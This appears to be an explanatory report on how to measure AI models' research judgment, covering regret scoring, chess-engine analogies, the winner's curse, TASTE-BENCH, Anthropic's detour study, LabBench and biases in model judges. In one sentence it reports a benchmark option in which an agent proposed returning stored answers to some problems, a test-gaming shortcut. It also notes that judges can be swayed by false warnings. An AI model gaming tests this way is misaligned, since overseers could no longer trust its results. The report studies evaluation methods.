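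With random choice as the baseline, model B in the first example has a skill of 76% and model A has −76%.

Simple rules can beat current language models too. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models 60 noisy measurements each to find the best candidate in a simulated laboratory. On an artificial set of candidates, all five ended with a worse pick than a simple rule did. The rule made small changes to its best candidate so far and sometimes measured that candidate again. The researchers gave the rule an advantage by tuning its number of repeat measurements after the runs. On one of two sets of real protein data, GPT-6.1 Sol's average pick was better than the rule's, though that lead is uncertain.

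### How chess researchers score moves

Chess researchers have long scored decisions by comparing each move with the alternatives in the same position. This gives them a larger sample than scoring whole games. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) notes that a professional might play only 50 games in a year, but with about 30 important decisions per game, those games provide 1,500 moves.

Guid and Bratko, in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, applied this to 14 world champions. The chess program Crafty evaluated more than 37,000 positions from their title matches. The main score was the average difference in value between Crafty's preferred move and the move played, or mean regret, in pawns. José Raúl Capablanca lost the least, 0.10 pawns per move, and Wilhelm Steinitz lost the most, 0.23.

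Capablanca also had the simplest positions. Guid and Bratko measured complexity by how much Crafty's top move changed as it searched further ahead. When they estimated how the champions would do in equally complex positions, Vladimir Kramnik came first. They also found that champions played the best move more often when it was much better than the second best, so accuracy depends partly on the positions a player faces.

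*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) used a stronger program, Rybka 3, to evaluate all the reasonable moves in each position. The evaluations show when several moves are nearly equal, in which case failing to match the program's first choice is weak evidence about skill. In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated about 2700, among the best in the world, matched the first choice 56.3% of the time. Players rated about 1600 matched it 42.9% of the time, but their average error was more than twice as large. According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), the world chess federation uses Regan's system to detect cheating. The system compares a player's matches with the number expected from someone of the same skill in the same positions.

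The difficulty of a decision can affect error rates more than the skill of the person making it. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied chess positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. It counted a move as a blunder if the move made that result worse. The share of legal moves that are blunders is the error rate of a player who moves at random, so it gives a baseline for each position. Raising this share by 0.2 increased amateurs' errors more than a drop of 600 rating points did. A research test should therefore compare models on the same decision points.

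### Positions already won or lost

Guid and Bratko left out moves where the best move and the one played both had values more than two pawns from equality. A winning player often chooses a safe move over the best one, and a losing player may gamble on a bad move that is hard to answer. Anderson and colleagues excluded lost positions because no move can make them worse.

Regan and Haworth dropped positions where either side was more than three pawns ahead. In the rest, they shrank the differences between moves as the advantage grew. For a player who stays ahead or level, the scaled error is

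ln(1 + value of the best move) − ln(1 + value of the move played)

The scaled loss is 0.41 for falling from half a pawn ahead to level, but 0.15 for falling from 2.5 pawns ahead to 2. Regan, Macieja and Haworth explain the scaling in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*. They found that unscaled errors were almost twice as large when a player was half a pawn ahead as when the game was nearly level, and they doubted that masters play half as well with a small lead. The 2015 paper *depth of satisficing* adds that average results follow an S-shaped curve as the engine's value rises, so an extra pawn matters less to a player who is already far ahead.

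In research, the closest equivalent is a decision point where every branch fails or every branch reaches the maximum score. Every model has zero regret there, so including many such points makes good and bad models harder to tell apart. The experimenter can leave these points out, but should identify them with separate rollouts, because luck can make equal options look different.

### Why engine depth mattered

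A chess engine's depth is the number of half-moves it looks ahead. Guid and Bratko ran Crafty at a depth of 12, and readers objected that it was weaker than the champions it was used to grade. Their follow-up, *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, compared Crafty's results at depths from 2 to 12 and repeated the analysis with three stronger programs. The average losses changed with both program and depth, but Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz always came in the same order. Players with similar scores could change places. Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Garry Kasparov at every depth, while Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov above Karpov.

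They recommend searching every position to the same depth. Deeper searches find better moves and also tend to give higher values to winning positions, so losses measured at different depths are not comparable. Likewise, regrets in a research test are comparable only if the continuation policy and branch length stay the same.

The follow-up also suggests that a fairly weak evaluator can rank players when their skill differs clearly and there are thousands of positions, but it doesn't show that such an evaluator can be trusted to judge a single move.

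### Where the likeness to research fails

Unlike research, chess has a complete list of legal moves and programs that play better than any person. Evaluating chess moves also takes much less compute than running research branches. Regan and Haworth needed six to eight hours on one processor core to analyse a whole game, while a single research rollout can take longer than that on an expensive GPU and still give a noisy result.

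Even in chess, an engine's value for a position may not be right for the people who play on from it. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) examined 1,661 opening positions that a strong engine considered almost exactly equal. After adjustment for the players' ratings, the typical position still favoured one side by about two percentage points, and the same positions tended to favour the same side among separate groups of players. Players choose their own openings, so the position may not be the cause. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) found that, from positions with the same expected score, people rated about 1500 scored roughly 0.08 points less per game than an engine set to a similar rating. These effects are modest, but in research, changing who finishes the work can reverse which option is better.

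Regan and Haworth expect their method to work in other fields where the options have "well-defined utilities". A research direction has no well-defined utility until the experimenter fixes the continuation policy.

### The apparent best option is partly lucky

The option with the highest measured value usually leads partly by luck. Suppose two options both succeed 50% of the time, so the true regret is zero whichever one a model picks. With eight rollouts each, their measured success rates will differ by about 0.20 on average. The model will pick the option with the lower measured rate half the time, so its measured regret will average 0.10, the same as model A's true regret in the first example.

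Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the problem. If the errors and the true values both follow bell curves, the measured value of the apparent best option is too high by an average of

κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where e is the standard error of each estimate, s is the spread of the true values, and κ (the Greek letter kappa) grows with the number of options. It is about 0.56 for two options and 1.03 for four. With four options, a spread of 0.10 and success rates near 50%, eight rollouts per option overstate the best value by about 0.16, and 40 rollouts by about 0.05.

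Hu and Tang observed the effect in software that rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. With 16 test questions, one such program's reported gain on a classification task averaged 38.8 points, but the gain on 600 unused questions was 19.2 points.

As with options dropped early, the fix is to measure the gap with fresh rollouts. The table shows the average result when the apparent best option is picked using a first batch of eight rollouts per option, with ties broken at random.

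| Model's pick | True regret | Measured with the same rollouts | Measured with fresh rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two 50% options | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| The 40% option instead of the 60% option | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| The 60% option instead of the 40% option | 0 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

Fresh rollouts remove the bias from selecting an option that scored well by chance, but their average slightly underestimates the best option's value when the first batch sometimes picks the wrong one. Their estimates are also still noisy. When Hu and Tang rescored their own self-improving systems on 64 unused questions, the average bias disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

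Comparing two models avoids the problem. In both columns, the measured regret of the 40% pick is 0.20 higher than that of the 60% pick, which is the true difference. The value of the apparent best option cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one regret from the other. This also works for comparing a model with a baseline, as long as the experimenter hasn't used those rollouts to choose which decision points to keep.

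Accuracy, by contrast, is unreliable when two options are nearly tied. If they succeed 51% and 49% of the time, a model that always picks the better one will score only about 53% accuracy when each option gets eight rollouts.

### Grouping decision points by task

A model that misunderstands a task may choose badly at every decision point in it, so treating those points as independent makes the error bars too narrow. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

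design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between points from the same task, and n is the average number of points per task. Dividing the total number of points by the design effect gives the number of independent points that would be equally informative.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) measured correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between agent sessions in the same code repository. If ρ is 0.15 and a test has 60 decision points, five from each of 12 tasks, the design effect is 1.6 and the 60 points are worth about 38 independent ones. Taking 20 points from each task would give 240 points, worth about 62 independent ones. Adding more points from the same 12 tasks could not raise that effective number above 80.

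A simple way to calculate the error bars is to resample whole tasks. The experimenter draws 12 tasks at random from the original 12, allowing repeats, then recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples groups this way. To compare two models, the experimenter should use the same resampled tasks for both, as *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) does with its 15 tasks.

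Error bars from so few tasks are still approximate. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8–12%.

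## Taking the answer from runs already on record

Using outcomes already on record takes far less computing than running new rollouts. If agents have attempted the same task several times and gone in different directions, an experimenter can ask a model to choose between those directions without running anything new.

Pan and colleagues built TASTE-BENCH on this idea. It has 502 questions, each with a task, a prefix and two options. It measures what they call "taste", the ability to make good decisions whose results appear only much later. In a similarly named test, TASTE, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) instead take the right answers from experienced researchers' preferences between AI safety proposals.

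### Two ways to find a fork in old runs

The questions come from two collections of runs. For software engineering, the researchers collected 2,677 graded attempts by running GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents on 517 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. For research, they downloaded 1,132 runs on 47 tasks from MALT, a public set of transcripts from METR, which evaluates AI agents. These runs used older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

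The first method compares two attempts at the same task, one that passed and one that failed. A generator model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads both attempts in full, finds where they diverged and describes the two directions in neutral language. The passing attempt's direction becomes the right answer, and the part of that attempt before the fork becomes the prefix. The embedding-repair question came from a pair like this.

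In another example, agents had to add sign-in settings to a chat program. The task listed five fields to include. One attempt copied only those five, while the other forwarded the whole block of data, which had two extra fields. A hidden test required an exact match, so only the first attempt passed.

The second method uses a detour, a single run in which the agent took one direction, failed, and then succeeded with another. The fork goes just before the agent took the first direction, and the direction that succeeded is the right answer. In one detour, an agent was looking for the formula behind a table of numbers and had worked out that part of it was 1/X4. It tried to fit the rest with a linear function of X3, which left errors of up to 0.54. Then it tried other functions of X3 and found the exact formula, 1/X4 + cos(X3).

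For each detour, the generator must quote four passages in order: the commitment to the first direction, the failure, the commitment to the second direction, and the evidence that the second direction worked. A program checks that the quotations are genuine and in the right order, and that the failure passage contains a sign of failure, such as an error message.

### From 4,657 candidates to 502 questions

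The generator accepted 1,809 of 4,657 candidate forks. Its instructions were to reject a pair if luck, a crash, a typo or a missing program explained the difference in results. It also had to reject a detour if nobody could have named the better option before seeing the failure.

Four other models then acted as judges. They first saw only the two options, and the researchers dropped the 1,080 questions that all four answered correctly. One dropped question had an option that openly proposed to return stored answers to three problems and nothing for the rest. On the remaining questions from paired engineering attempts, this filtering pushed one judge's accuracy without the prefix well below chance but left the other three between 56% and 64%.

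The judges next saw the full record, and the researchers kept a question only if all four agreed with its label, which left 502 questions. One rejected question was about two attacks on an image classifier. In the prefix, one attack succeeded on 80% of the images tried and the other on 43%. The weaker attack was labelled as the right answer because the stronger one later ran out of time, although the task had not mentioned a time limit.

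This second filter does little to detect luck. The judges saw each branch's score and whether it had passed when they decided which option had produced the better outcome, so a judge could agree with the label just by reading the result.

| | Paired attempts | Detours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 124 | 266 | 390 |
| Research | 48 | 64 | 112 |

The research part has only 48 paired questions, drawn from just eight tasks. The published error bars are calculated as if every question were independent. If the correlation between questions from the same task is 0.15, the 48 questions provide about as much information as 27 independent ones.

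### How 14 models scored

Each model answered every question in both orders and got credit for a question only if both answers were right. The main score is the average of the engineering and research percentages. The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | Main score | Engineering | Research | Right in both orders | Right in one | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 292 | 54 | 156 |
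| GPT-5.5 | 59.5% | 55.6% | 63.4% | 288 | 50 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 46.7% | 64.3% | 254 | 51 | 197 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 267 | 83 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.0% | 43.6% | 54.5% | 231 | 99 | 172 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 37.7% | 41.5% | 33.9% | 200 | 137 | 165 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly better than chance, but by less than its main score of 59.7% suggests. A model that guesses afresh each time would score 25%, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same option in both orders on 448 questions. A model that consistent would be right in both orders about 45% of the time even if its preferences had nothing to do with the labels. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 292 of the 448, or 65%, compared with the 50% expected by chance on those questions.

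The top three models are practically tied on research questions. Claude Opus 5 got 72 right, GPT-5.5 got 71 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 70. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had an advantage overall because it wrote the questions.

Pan and colleagues checked whether TASTE-BENCH measures something different from general ability by comparing its main scores with results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix software problems. The correlation across 11 models was 0.63, but it was 0.37 on TASTE-BENCH's engineering questions, which should match SWE-bench Verified most closely. GPT-5.5 ranked eighth on SWE-bench Verified and second on TASTE-BENCH, while DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth and tenth. With so few models, though, the true correlation for the main score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.89, so the two tests might measure nearly the same thing or almost unrelated things.

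The best TASTE-BENCH score is probably out of date. The published scores stop at models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and stronger ones have come out since. In TasteVal, which tests choices in live runs, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, although final scores rose much more slowly.

### When the evidence comes later

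Some choices are easy to justify from the prefix, while others make sense only after further work. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 to sort the questions by how far past the prefix an observer would have to see before the right answer was clearly justified.

| Where the deciding evidence is | Questions | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact in the prefix | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% |
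| Several hints in the prefix | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| The first result after the choice | 56 | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| A completed check or more work | 69 | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that models struggle to predict later work. That is probably part of the explanation for the bottom row, but not all of it. If the prefix contained no useful evidence, a consistent model should still prefer the right option about half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in both orders on only 15 of these 69 questions. Unless its inconsistent answers were heavily concentrated in this group, it must have preferred the option marked wrong on most of these questions.

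One reason could be that in research the option that looks better sometimes turns out worse. Another is that 45 of the 69 questions are detours, where the wrong option is always one that a capable agent chose first, and a similar model will tend to favor the same option.

Bad labels could have the same effect. GPT-5.5 was shown the right answer before it judged where the evidence for that answer was. If a worse option had won by luck, the prefix would contain little evidence for it, and the question would tend to end up in the bottom row. The fall in accuracy may therefore reflect less reliable labels as well as harder predictions.

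More reasoning made little difference to accuracy over all the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.2% at its lowest tested reasoning setting and 56.0% at its highest. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 43.4% with no reasoning to 45.6%, and the data are compatible with a gain of up to about 6 points. On the research questions alone, Luna's accuracy rose from 43.8% to 54.5%, or about 12 more correct answers. The evidence that more reasoning doesn't help is therefore stronger for engineering questions than for research questions.

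### Pairs that never shared a saved state

As with the embedding repair, the two attempts in a pair may not have started from equivalent positions, because the generator matched them only after they had run. The researchers tried to limit this by pairing attempts by the same model first. All 48 research pairs and 111 of the 124 engineering pairs are same-model pairs. The generator also had to reject a pair if the two choices addressed different problems, or if differences before the fork already showed which option was better. These rules help, but they depend on a model detecting the relevant differences in two long transcripts.

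Taking the prefix from the winning attempt could give away the answer, because agents often hint in their notes at what they will do next. The prefix has to stop before the agent commits to a direction, which removes the most obvious hints. In the sign-in example, the winning agent leaned in its notes towards passing on the whole block, the option that lost. An experimenter could measure any remaining effect by showing some models the losing attempt's prefix instead.

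Each direction also ran only once, so luck can determine which one is labeled better, even in pairs chosen for their opposite outcomes. Two equally good directions, each with a 50% chance of success, will have opposite outcomes half the time. If one direction succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, a judge that always picks the better direction would agree with only about 69% of the labels.

The main safeguard is that the generator must quote evidence from after the fork that connects the choice to the result. The connection is convincing in the sign-in example because the two extra fields would fail the hidden test every time. The scores also suggest that the labels for paired engineering attempts are more than 69% accurate, since GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 75.8% of them in both orders. The highest score for the paired research questions was 64.6%, so the results can't rule out that many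 of those labels are wrong.

Even if luck had no effect on a label, the label would hold only for the agents that made the runs. In the research part, those agents were older than the models tested.

### Detours that ended well

In a detour, the second direction may have worked partly because the agent had already tried the first and failed. The agent might have learned something from the failure or reused code from the first attempt. The generator had to reject cases where only the failure revealed the better option, but in the remaining cases the better option might still have worked less well if the agent had tried it first.

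A more basic difficulty is that the run succeeded after taking the option marked wrong. In one engineering detour, an agent changed the default output of some documentation functions. Three of 28 tests failed, so it put the change elsewhere, and all 28 passed. The record therefore contains one successful rollout of the option marked wrong and no rollout of the option marked right that started at the fork. If the detour added only one test run, regret was close to zero.

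Detours make up two-thirds of the benchmark and test whether a model would have spotted a problem sooner than the original agent did. Spotting a problem sooner saves time, which can decide the result when the budget is tight, but it is different from choosing the direction with the higher branch value.

### What the human reviewers agreed on

Two reviewers each looked at 100 questions, 30 of which the filters had removed. They first chose an option, then read summaries of what had happened and said which decision had been better. Their second answers matched the label in 170 of 172 cases (98.8%).

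The reviewers had seen the outcomes by then, so the agreement mainly confirms that the labels match the records. Pan and colleagues do not report how often they were right before seeing the outcomes, which would have given a human score to compare with the models' scores.

The 172 cases also leave out 28 answers in which a reviewer gave no clear preference. Reviewers could say that neither decision was really better, or that the choice didn't explain the difference in outcomes, and those are the answers that bear most directly on cause. One reviewer gave 13 such answers and the other gave 15, but the published totals imply that they did so on the same question only twice. If each had picked questions at random, the expected overlap would also be about two:

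100 × 0.13 × 0.15 ≈ 2

The reviewers agreed almost perfectly on which option had won, but there was no sign in this small sample that they agreed on when the choice had mattered.

### Training a model and giving its advice to an agent

The researchers also used the engineering questions to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. One copy, the teacher, was given the right answer and wrote out reasoning that led to it. Another copy, the student, learned to produce the same reasoning from the question alone. The researchers split the 390 questions into two halves with no tasks in common, trained a student on each half and tested it on the other.

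Accuracy in both orders rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When the researchers combined each model's answers from the two orders into one decision, the student chose the right option on 287 questions and the untrained model on 207.

The student had learned something that carried over to new tasks, but not necessarily better judgment about the run. The same generator and filters produced both halves, and in 68% of the questions the wrong option was an agent's first idea. A student that learned to distrust the obvious option would improve without reading the prefix any more carefully. Testing the student on the options alone would help separate these explanations.

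In another experiment, an agent running on the untrained model attempted 41 tasks with and without advice. The advice described forks from earlier runs on the same tasks, including which direction to take and which to avoid.

| Advice | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| The student's choice at each fork | 33.7% |
| The right answer at each fork | 39.0% |

With the right answers, the agent solved 16 tasks instead of six, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This is the strongest evidence that the choices in TASTE-BENCH matter, because it comes from new work the agent did.

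It is less clear how much of the gain came from choosing well. One note included an instruction to replace a test that looked for the text "PKCS#11 HSM keys" with one that would work for other systems, which reveals part of the solution. Advice with the two directions swapped would still draw attention to the right piece of code. The notes also included an instruction to run tests before submitting, which could help by itself.

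The student was right at 77 of the 98 forks in these tasks. Advice chosen by coin flip would be right at about 49 and would contain the same clues and instructions. The experiment did not test such advice, so it shows that the notes helped, but not how much of the improvement came from the student's judgment. An agent facing a new task would also have no earlier runs to prepare such notes from.

### Predicting results from the idea alone

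Other tests leave out the trajectory and have a model predict which of two ideas or solutions scored better when someone carried it out. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of ideas from published papers and labels as better the idea that won on more benchmarks. Each pair has at least three benchmarks, so one lucky result matters less than in TASTE-BENCH.

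GPT-4.1 got about half of the 1,585 test pairs right, counting only pairs it answered correctly in both orders. After training on 6,000 older pairs, and with help from a program that searched earlier papers, it got 77% right. On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system got 29 right, while the majority vote of five experts got 22. It also correctly predicted 21 of 33 results from unpublished projects, which is encouraging, but 33 results are too few to be conclusive.

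Training also helped on a larger set. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A trained 8-billion-parameter model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, compared finished programs instead of ideas, using 895 solutions that agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks. Given the code and a report on the data, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better of two solutions 61.5% of the time, and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Running both programs and comparing their validation scores identified the winner on the final test only 72.2% of the time, so 100% may not be a realistic target for a prediction.

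Newer models do better in a setting closer to a true fork. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) started from a working solution and had a model propose four changes to it, then two further changes to each result, so all the changes proposed at one point started from the same code. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would raise or lower the score 82% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 78%, and GPT-6 Astra 76%. This is easier than choosing between two promising directions, because half of the proposals were meant to make the score worse. Each change also ran only once, and the score measures its immediate effect, not where it might lead.

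Claude Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the size of the effects (R² = 0.49). Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes, because a change of 2 units corresponded to a prediction of only about 1.2. But a well-calibrated forecaster would show this pattern too, since it should make cautious predictions when it is unsure. Their figures also allow the reverse calculation, how much the score really changed for each unit of predicted change:

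0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

where 0.61 is the slope of predicted against actual change. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5's predictions were slightly too large.

Reasoning helped in both of these studies, unlike in TASTE-BENCH. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.3% of the time with reasoning and 55.9% without it on a smaller set of pairs, and Claude Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. The difference may arise because models in these tests see complete code, which they can work through in detail, whereas a TASTE-BENCH option is a short description of work that nobody has done yet. No study has tested this explanation directly.

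Knowledge of earlier experiments can help far more than extra reasoning. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the effects of changes to a small language model's training. They measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match. More reasoning raised the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648. Adding records of earlier experiments in the same setting, with reasoning still at its lowest level, raised it to 0.892. Records from other settings helped less, raising the average across five training setups from 0.63 to 0.73. A model's score on a frozen decision may therefore depend heavily on how many relevant results the prefix contains.

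## Letting a judge who knows the ending compare next steps

Old runs contain outcomes only for directions somebody tried. If a model proposes something new, an experimenter can ask a judge who knows how the session ended whether the proposal would have been better than what the researcher did. Anthropic used this method in *When AI builds itself*, which the Anthropic Institute published in June 2026.

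### The detour study

The study used real sessions from January to March 2026. In each, a researcher at the company worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why training kept crashing or why a model scored low on a benchmark.

1. The team found a moment when the researcher took a detour, a direction that led the session off course before it got back on track. They used 129 such moments.

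2. They showed a Claude model only the work before the detour and asked what it would do next.

3. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step.

Nine models took the test. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of its comparisons, Opus 4.6 won 55%, Opus 4.7 won 59%, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%. Anthropic gives a figure of 22% for 2024 in a post carried by PulseAugur, a news aggregator. That is presumably the score of Claude 3 Haiku, the only model from that year in the chart.

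The chart also has a practical ceiling, set by an "ideal" answer from a model that could see the whole session, including the ending. The tested models can't be expected to match this answer, because it draws on information that nobody had at the time of the decision.

To check the judge, the team repeated the test at 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

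With 129 moments, the 95% margin of error for Mythos Preview is

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 129) ≈ 0.083

or about 8 points either way, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 72%. For Opus 4.5 the range is 42% to 60%. If the two results were independent, the gain of 13 points would have a margin of about 12. Both models faced the same moments, so the margin is probably smaller, but the size of the gain is still uncertain. The rise from 22% is much too large to be due to chance.

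### Why 51% does not mean parity

The team chose the 129 moments because the researcher's choice in each had room for improvement. Anthropic therefore says the test "isn't a like-for-like comparison" of model and human judgment.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose every decision has two possible directions, and a researcher picks the better one 70% of the time. A coin flip is a worse guide than this researcher. But where the researcher chose wrongly, the coin picks the better direction half the time and the same direction the other half. If ties count as half a win, it scores 75%. Where the researcher chose well, it scores 25%. Over all decisions, its score is

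0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 25% = 40%

Winning is harder in the real test because a model writes its own proposal, which can be worse than the researcher's step. But a model can win most comparisons at detours and still have worse judgment overall.

The control moments allow a rough calculation with real figures. If a share f of a researcher's decisions resemble the detours and the rest resemble the controls, the model's overall win rate is

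f × 64% + (1 − f) × 20%

This reaches 50% only if f is about 68%, and it is about 24% if one decision in ten is a detour. Neither figure is a good estimate of how Claude compares with researchers, since many decisions fall between the two groups and the 20% is not specific to Mythos Preview. But the answer depends heavily on the mix of moments.

Comparing models with one another is safer, and Anthropic mainly uses the result this way. Every model faced the same moments and the same human choices, so the selection can't explain why Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.5.

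### Later tests of Claude's research judgment

The detour test is not among the measures of AI research ability in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and it does not appear in the section headings of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the next card. The 64% for Mythos Preview therefore seems to be the latest published result, although stronger Claude models have come out since.

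The 5.1 card has results from a different internal test, CoBench. The model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the root cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers identified. This grader also knows the ending, but it only has to compare a diagnosis with an established fact. The judge in the detour study has to imagine how an untried step would have gone. However, CoBench tests whether a model can explain a problem, which is only part of deciding what to do next. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

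METR also tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found it below expert level on the two tests that needed the most judgment: an open-ended research project with a written report, and a set of conceptual arguments. Mythos 5.1 is newer than Mythos Preview, so this is another reason not to take the 64% as evidence that Claude chooses better than researchers do.

### Grading against what a laboratory decided

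A test can also base its answers on what experts decided at the time. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), of the company Gamow Labs, built the 20 tasks in *LabBench* from records of drug discovery and genomics work in wet labs, where scientists handle chemicals and living cells. An agent gets the records that existed at a decision point, without the laboratory's interpretation or decision, and must commit to a next step. Its answer is marked on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

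Five agents attempted each task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria (95% interval 34–48%) and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5% (33–49%). The other three scored between 18.4% and 29.6%.

The agents were better at interpreting old experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In one task, a compound that killed cells had strongly activated NF-κB, a signalling system inside them, but nobody had tested whether this activation caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed that test but ranked it second.

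Some of this weakness may come from how Gamow Labs built the tasks. The company reworked any task that a solver passed trivially, which lowers scores and may favour decisions where the laboratory did something unexpected.

A laboratory's decision also may not have been the best one. The laboratory may have chosen an experiment because the materials were already in the freezer, and the records can't show what a rejected experiment would have found. An agent with a better plan than the laboratory's would lose marks. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* makes the related point that a good test has to separate a laboratory's idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning. Biologists checked every LabBench task, which should remove obvious errors, but they couldn't supply the results of the rejected experiments. Of the 406 criteria, 182 were not met by any agent, and the scores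 alone can't show how many of those were hard and how many were peculiar to one laboratory.

To check whether the criteria were unreasonable, Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong. To each task they added one sentence that pointed to evidence the agent already had but didn't give the answer. GPT-6 Astra then made the laboratory's decision in all five, and its average score on these tasks rose from 33% to 64%.

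In the NF-κB task, the hint was to prioritize the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander, and the score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. In a task about cutting DNA into fragments, all five agents had preferred the condition with the longer typical fragment (238 base pairs rather than 210) and overlooked a large amount of uncut DNA. When told to judge the whole range of sizes, GPT-6 Astra chose the same condition as the laboratory, but its total score rose only from 35% to 40%.

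Each hinted task ran once, but GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to have made all five decisions correctly by luck. If it had a 20% chance of making each one correctly without help, it would get all five right only 0.03% of the time. It was therefore capable of making these decisions.

Reilly and colleagues also conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. The hints are weaker evidence for this because whoever wrote them knew the answer. Working out which evidence matters is a large part of a research decision, and an agent given the hint didn't have to do it. A useful comparison would be to give the agent hints about other evidence in the same records. If it changed its decision just as readily, it would be following instructions rather than recalling what it knew.

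TASTE, by contrast, uses experts' preferences rather than outcomes, so hindsight can't affect its labels. But the experts often disagreed. Baig and colleagues estimate that agreement was 53% before the experts discussed the proposals, and 77% on the 92 pairs kept after discussion and filtering. Claude Fable 5 matched the labels 60% of the time, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

### Comparing a real step with an imagined one

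In the detour study, nobody carried out the models' proposals. The judge could see every bug and delay that followed the researcher's step but saw only a description of the model's step, which might have run into the same bugs. This gives the model an advantage. When Canale and Soulis ran the corrections that models had suggested for failed runs, some that looked reasonable never worked.

A judge who knows the ending may also treat a good gamble as a mistake. Suppose a training run keeps crashing, and a two-hour test has a 40% chance of finding the cause and saving ten hours of other work. On average, running the test saves

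0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 hours

But 60% of the time the test finds nothing, and the session contains a two-hour detour. A model that proposed skipping the test would look better than the researcher at that point, although skipping it adds two hours on average. The tests that did find something would not appear among the detours.

The judge may also favor advice that fits the known ending only through luck or vagueness. If the crashes came from a damaged data file, a proposal to "check the data and the settings" looks perceptive, but it would have looked just as perceptive if the settings had been at fault. Lucky guesses average out between models over many moments, but a model that habitually gives vague advice would keep its advantage. Requiring one concrete action reduces this problem, as it does with free proposals.

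The control moments don't rule out hindsight bias. A judge that relied too much on the ending would favour the model after a detour and the researcher after a strong move, which is the pattern in the results. But the ending alone can't explain the results, because every model was judged with the same endings and win rates still ranged from 22% to 64%, so the content of the proposals must have mattered.

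### How easily outside information sways a judge

Direct tests of hindsight in model judges are hard to find, but related studies give reason for concern. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false warning from a supposed expert affected a judge's verdict even though the judge could check the facts. Two judges inspected an agent's work to see whether it had moved a database correctly, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had received the warning failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99.

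*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how seeing an earlier score affects a judge. It tested remedies on only one combination of model and task, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect there. Telling a judge to ignore the ending may therefore not work either.

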